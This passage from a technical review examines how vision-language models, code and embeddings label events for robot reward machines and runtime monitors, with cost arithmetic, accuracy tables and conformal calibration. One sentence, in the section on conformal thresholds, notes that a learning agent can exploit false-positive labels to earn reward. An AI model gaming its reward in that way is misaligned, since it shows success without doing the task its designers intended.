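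The generated files suggest that this safeguard mattered. As printed, the *Minecraft*-like machine has a transition to an undeclared state. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the first state, where the agent is still looking for wood. A program that followed the file strictly would reward only the collection of wood. The training software may have interpreted the file more loosely, since the agent learned the whole sequence. In one MiniGrid task, a function tests whether the agent has entered the goal room by checking that it stands in the leftmost five columns, which would be wrong for a different floor plan. A comment in the code describes this as an example check.

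Mistakes like these are easier to find than a VLM's because a person can read the line of code and correct it. They are also consistent, so a wrong limit affects every episode in the same way, and a learning agent can rely on it.

People made corrections for some of the environments. In one, the first machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key. In another, it had too few intermediate rewards. With the robot arm, the events were right but the reward values were wrong, and the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. This shows that correct labels do not guarantee the intended behaviour. A person then rescaled the rewards.

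Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open models of different sizes write the machines, the code and the instructions for a further 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models produced correct results more often, but another language model judged the files and no person checked them, so the scores share some of the weakness of any model-based label.

The main limit of ARM-FM is that its code must read the state of the environment. The function for the key works because MiniGrid stores the carried object under a name. The robot-arm tasks supply the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers. A camera in a kitchen supplies neither object names nor positions, so the code would first need a vision system to produce them.

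Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that a labelling function can be any true-or-false test, including code or a query to another model. A designer could therefore use code where the robot has reliable data, such as its own joint angles and actions, and a VLM for the rest. RM-VLM already does this on a small scale when it uses the action record to correct the time of a pickup.

### Language models that read a description of the state

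A language model can also judge the state from text, without images. For example, a program could write "drawer extended by 3 cm, lock off, cube on table" and ask the model which propositions hold.

*STO-RL* (2026), by Chengyang Gu, Yuxin Pan and colleagues, comes close to this. According to Parac and Ardon, a language model there maps states made up of a few numbers directly to sub-goals and supplies their order, which then shapes the agent's reward. The method uses no automaton and makes no allowance for errors in the mapping. In the earlier *Motif* (2023), as Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe it, a language model produces preferences based on text captions, and a reward model learns from those preferences. This gives a general reward without any named propositions.

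Describing the scene in text removes the problem of reading the image, but doesn't settle what counts as "open". It is also useful in few cases. If a program can write that the drawer extends by 3 cm, it can compare that number with a limit, which is faster and always gives the same result. A language model is more useful when the description is already in ordinary language, such as the messages in a text-based game or an operator's log, because a fixed rule would have to anticipate every way of reporting the same event.

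## Speed and cost: labelling every step, labelling in advance, and monitoring live

Unlike labelling code, a large VLM needs a fraction of a second of computing time for every answer, and an agent may train for millions of steps with several propositions to label at each. Parac and Ardon report how many GPU-hours Gemma's labels took (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Their figures let us estimate how much computing time it would take to query the VLM at every step.

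### The cost of asking at every step

In GeoGrid, Gemma labelled 46,890 recorded frames for five propositions in about 30 GPU-hours. The rest is arithmetic:

46,890 × 5 = 234,450 judgements,

234,450 / (30 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2.2 judgements per second.

The online training in GeoGrid ran for ten million steps. At the same rate, the labels for one training run would take

10,000,000 × 5 × 30 / 234,450 ≈ 6,400 GPU-hours.

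A whole training run took about 3 GPU-hours without the VLM. Querying the VLM at every step would take about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours, or about 128,000 for four tasks with five runs each.

The actual amount of computation could be even higher. Gemma labelled the recordings one episode at a time, so about 47 frames shared a scene description and a pair of reference images. In online training, the program needs the current label before the agent takes its next step. Gemma would therefore have to process the description and both reference images again with each new frame, unless the software can store and reuse them.

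GeoGrid contains only 640 different pictures, so Gemma could label each one once, in about 25 minutes at the same rate, and a program could look up the labels afterwards. A lookup table would be useless for a robot, because its camera hardly ever produces exactly the same picture twice.

### Labelling a recording once

Parac and Ardon avoid the problem by labelling a fixed set of recordings before training. The last column gives the cost of the offline training runs that used the labels, calculated for four tasks with five runs each.

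| Environment | What Gemma answered | Labelling, GPU-hours | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 234,450 yes/no judgements | about 30 | 50 |
| OGBench-Scene | 500,000 yes/no judgements | 70 | 80 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | about 30,000 questions, each on a whole episode | 125 | 170 |

Labelling took less compute than training in every environment. In OGBench-Scene, this depended on labelling only every tenth frame, since labelling every frame at the same speed would have taken about 700 GPU-hours.

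In MiniWorld-Pickup, each question took about 15 seconds and covered 146 frames on average, or about ten frames per second. That is roughly five times the rate in the other two environments, probably because Gemma had to return one frame number instead of a value for every frame.

A new task that uses the same propositions needs no further labelling. A new proposition would require another pass over the recordings, which would take about 6 GPU-hours in GeoGrid and 14 in OGBench-Scene.

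However, recordings contain only the situations that the recorded behaviour reached, and an agent that learns online will encounter others. A finished policy also needs labels while it runs, to update its reward machine. For both purposes, Parac and Ardon distilled Gemma's labels into a small image classifier.

The classifier is fast enough for online training. Ten million steps took 3 GPU-hours, or about 930 steps per second, including simulation and policy training. The classifier therefore supplies at least 4,600 labels per second, about 2,000 times Gemma's rate.

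In MiniWorld-Pickup, distillation also makes labels available sooner. Gemma can produce a label only after the episode has ended, but the small network compares two successive frames whenever the agent performs the pickup action, so it can detect the pickup immediately.

### Which errors distillation removes

The table compares Gemma's labels with those of the classifiers trained on them, in percent.

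| Propositions | Precision, Gemma | Precision, distilled | Recall, Gemma | Recall, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 94.5 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, all five | 99.0 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| OGBench-Scene: drawer open | 56.3 | 64.2 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| OGBench-Scene: window fully open | 42.8 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 37.6 |

If the small network learns Gemma's usual answer for each kind of picture, distillation amounts to a majority vote over similar frames. Each GeoGrid picture occurs about 73 times on average in the recordings. If Gemma is wrong about a picture 40% of the time, at random, the majority of 73 answers has about a 4% chance of being wrong. If Gemma is wrong 60% of the time, that chance rises to about 96%, and a network that learns the wrong majority answer will repeat it nearly every time it sees that picture.

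For the drawer labels, distillation cut the share of missed open drawers from about 10% to 3.5%, but the false positive rate fell only from about 33% to 25%. Most of the false reports of an open drawer therefore seem to depend on what the picture looks like.

The window labels show this more clearly. Gemma answered "no" more often than "yes" whether or not the window was fully open. If its errors had been random, a network trained on these answers would have learned to output "no" every time, which would have raised accuracy to 63.9%. Instead, the network labelled about a third of all frames "fully open", and its accuracy was 58.3%. Gemma's mistakes must therefore follow something visible in the image that the network could learn, such as the position of the arm. The network would also have reproduced the mistakes if it had memorised its training labels, but then the drawer labels should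 not have improved.

More recordings of the same kind would not correct such errors, because most of their labels would be wrong in the same way. Asking the model a better question or giving it a clearer view might correct them.

### Skipping frames in a recorded video

Distillation requires a labelling run for every new set of propositions, which is impractical when each user asks a different question. NeuS-QA, the system that answers questions about long videos by building a video automaton, has exactly this difficulty. It queries a VLM about every proposition in every short window of frames, so

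labelling time = number of windows × number of propositions × time per query.

In *RT-NeuS*, Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 550 seconds per question and estimated that NeuS-QA is up to 130 times slower than prompting a VLM directly. They reduced the first two factors.

The first change is to ask the VLM about all propositions together. It processes a window's frames once, stores the result, and then processes only the text of each proposition.

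The second is to skip windows. A small CLIP model compares one or two frames per second with the propositions. The program discards frames that match none of them and labels those frames zero for every proposition. If a remaining frame is nearly identical to the last kept frame (a similarity of at least 0.9), it normally inherits that frame's labels, although the VLM still checks the two frames on either side of each kept frame.

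A third change affects the answering step but not the labelling. NeuS-QA gives the answering model one continuous segment, which may contain a long, irrelevant stretch between two events. RT-NeuS cuts that stretch out. The table shows the results of adding the changes one by one, with InternVL2.5-8B as the answering model.

| Version | VLM calls per question | Seconds per question | Correct answers |
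|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-QA | 1,206 | 549.8 | 61.9% |
| + all propositions in one call | 268 | 151.6 | 61.2% |
| + skipped windows | 56 | 43.5 | 60.2% |
| + several short segments | 56 | 41.7 | 67.1% |

The full system is about 13 times faster and 5 points more accurate than NeuS-QA. The labelling shortcuts alone lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, or about five questions if there were 307 in total, as the percentages imply. A difference that small could be chance. Liang and colleagues do not report results for the new segments with complete labelling, so it is unclear whether the shortcuts reduce the final system's accuracy.

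The speedup grows with the length of the video because long videos contain more irrelevant material to skip. The system was 1.8 times faster on 15-second clips and 14.6 times faster on hour-long videos, which it processed in 64 seconds instead of 936.

RT-NeuS processes an hour of video in about a minute, but it is not a live monitor because it checks the formula only after labelling the whole recording. All three benchmarks use recorded videos. The filters use only nearby frames, so they could in principle run on a live stream with a short delay.

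Liang and colleagues write that the system keeps the formal guarantees of its predecessor. The model checker calculates correctly from the labels it receives, but the VLM now examines only about a fifth of the windows, and the other labels are copies or zeros. The researchers set the first filter to keep doubtful frames because the VLM never processes discarded frames and so can't correct the filter's mistakes.

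If the filter discards the only frame that shows an event, the search may miss the clip, and a rule forbidding the event would then count as satisfied. The duplicate filter poses a similar risk for object states. CLIP may rate two pictures of a kitchen as almost identical even though a drawer has opened a few centimetres between them, and the second picture would then get the first one's label, "shut".

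### Events between two frames

Sampling video at fixed intervals can also miss an event, even without a filter. Suppose a robot must never touch a vase, so the formula is G ¬contact. The robot then brushes against the vase for 0.3 seconds. At one frame per second, there is a 30% chance that a frame captures the contact. If the model's recall is 0.9, the chance that it reports the contact is 27%. In the other 73% of cases, the trace contains no contact and the formula counts as satisfied.

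Interpolation does not help, because the frames before and after both correctly show no contact. Even a perfect VLM would raise the chance only from 27% to 30%.

Sampling more often catches more contacts but also gives the VLM more chances to produce a false positive. The last column assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% and one minute without contact.

| Frames per second | Chance of reporting the 0.3-second contact | Chance of a false violation in one minute |
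|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.45 |

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Ten frames per second would help less if the gripper hid the contact in all three frames that cover it. Correlated false positives would make the last column less severe.

Sampling can also hide the order of lasting events. If a robot unlocks and opens a drawer between two sampled frames, the propositions "unlocked" and "open" become true at the same step, and a formula that requires unlocking strictly before opening would fail.

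The best remedy is often to choose a proposition that describes a lasting visible change. A vase lying on its side remains visible in later frames, as does an object's absence in MiniWorld-Pickup. A light touch leaves no visible trace, so a force sensor would label it better than a camera.

### Waiting for the answer

Even if a frame shows the event, a live monitor has to wait for the VLM's output. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which warns when a learned robot policy is failing. Sentinel judges progress on a whole task and uses no propositions or formula, but any live VLM labeller would face the same delay. Sentinel dates from 2024 and uses GPT-4o, so newer models may be faster and more accurate.

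Sentinel periodically sends GPT-4o the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress, then answers "ok" or "failure". Its mean response time was 14.0 seconds.

Agia pairs the VLM with a much faster check that does not interpret images. The policy repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, and successive plans overlap in time. If the plans keep differing where they overlap, the robot is behaving erratically. A threshold fitted on successful runs sets how much difference is normal.

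The table shows results from ten successful and ten failed runs in which a real robot had to push a chair under a table. Detection time is measured from the start of each run.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

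GPT-4o's detection time is shorter than its mean response time, so it is probably the time of the last frame in the query and doesn't include the wait for the answer. With that wait included, the warning would arrive about 27 seconds into the run.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box, GPT-4o detected 77% of failures and accepted 91% of successful runs. Given one image instead of a video, it classified every successful run as a failure.

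Agia argues that the delay is acceptable because a robot that has stalled or is steadily doing the wrong thing does not need to be stopped at once, while the plan comparison catches the urgent cases. The same division would suit a logical specification. A slow VLM can confirm that the robot has put the cube in the drawer, since the cube will still be there 14 seconds later. With a rule such as "never touch the vase", the VLM could only record the violation afterwards.

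A robot that needs five labels ten times per second would need about 23 GPUs at Gemma's GeoGrid rate, but the extra GPUs would not shorten the delay before each answer.

### Distances to reference images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by defining a proposition with example images instead of a question in words. An image encoder such as CLIP's converts each image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar scenes should have embeddings that lie close together.

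In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), a typical proposition holds at step t if the current embedding z_t is close enough to at least one of the reference embeddings z_g:

min over all g of d(z_t, z_g) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance and ε a threshold. Formulas combine these propositions with "not", "and" and "until", as in LTL.

In the paper's example, the rule is that "the object is not grasped" should always hold. Over four steps, the distances to the reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The first three steps satisfy the proposition, and the fourth violates it, when the gripper grasps the object. The monitor also returns the smallest margin, here about −0.02, which measures how clearly the system met or broke the rule.

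One pass through the encoder is enough to check every proposition, and each additional proposition adds only a few distance calculations. This should be far faster than generating text, although the main experiments measure accuracy, not speed.

Labelling the data takes the most effort. Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold using trajectories with a true label at every step. They either pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, or use conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often a prediction will hold on new data of the same kind.

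For the second method, the program finds the largest distance in each calibration trajectory at which the proposition was still true. It sorts these n distances and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new trajectory, all true instances then fall within the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a 90% guarantee (α = 0.1), k exceeds n unless there are at least nine trajectories, so nine is the minimum. A 99% guarantee takes at least 99.

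The guarantee covers recall but does not limit false positives. In a simple driving simulation, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. This trade-off suits a proposition that the robot must avoid, because a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, but it does not suit one that earns a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit false positives.

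The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A policy that keeps learning changes that distribution.

With the F1 threshold, ETL reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 in the driving simulation and got the order of two goals right every time. In three simulated robot-arm tasks the average was 0.82, but in a block-sorting task it was only 0.59. On five recordings of real robots, ETL scored 0.81 and a VLM scored 0.39. This comparison is weak evidence against VLMs in general, because the VLM was Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model from 2024, and ETL had reference images to compare with.

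An embedding describes the whole scene, so the embedding of a reference image of an open drawer also encodes the arm, the light and the cube. If these affect the distance between embeddings more than the drawer does, no threshold will separate open from shut. Kapoor and colleagues name this dependence on the encoder as a main limitation. In the one real recording where ETL got the order wrong, the phases lay close together in the embedding space.

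### One calibration for many formulas

ETL's conformal guarantee applies to one proposition at a time. If a formula uses three propositions, each with a 90% guarantee, the guarantee that all three hold together is in general only 70%. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) removes this loss for a whole family of formulas.

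Their propositions are physical margins. For "at least 2 metres from the pedestrian", the margin is the distance minus 2 metres, which is positive when the rule holds. The designer first lists temporal building blocks, such as "the car has kept this distance for the last 20 steps" or "the car has stopped at some point in the last 50 steps". An encoder then learns to estimate the margin of each block from recent images.

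Any formula that joins these blocks with "and" and "or" needs no further training. The margin of "a and b" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "a or b" is the larger. If calibration shows that no estimate exceeds the truth by more than q, then

min(â, b̂) − q ≤ min(a, b) and max(â, b̂) − q ≤ max(a, b),

where â and b̂ are the estimates. One calibration therefore covers every formula in the family, however many blocks it joins.

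Suppose the estimated margins for a pedestrian and a cyclist are 1.5 and 0.8 metres, and q is 0.5. The monitor can certify that the car kept its distance from both, with at least 0.3 metres to spare. If the estimate for the cyclist were 0.4 metres, the lower bound would be −0.1, and the monitor could not certify that the car kept its distance even if it had.

Hoxha and colleagues prove that the margins of the building blocks are the minimum information this kind of calculation needs to support the whole family. They also tested a simpler monitor that estimates only the current margins and stores earlier ones. It is easier to train and gave tighter bounds over short periods, but over long periods the bounds from the building blocks were up to four times tighter. Both monitors met their guarantee on real driving data from Waymo.

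The method can certify only what the designer put in the list. An order such as "first red, then green" needs its own building block or separate time windows for the two events. The encoder also has to learn from episodes that pair images with true distances and speeds, so this approach is even further from zero-shot than ETL. A VLM could supply some of the missing labels for either method, but the conformal guarantee would then apply to agreement with the VLM's answers, including its systematic mistakes.
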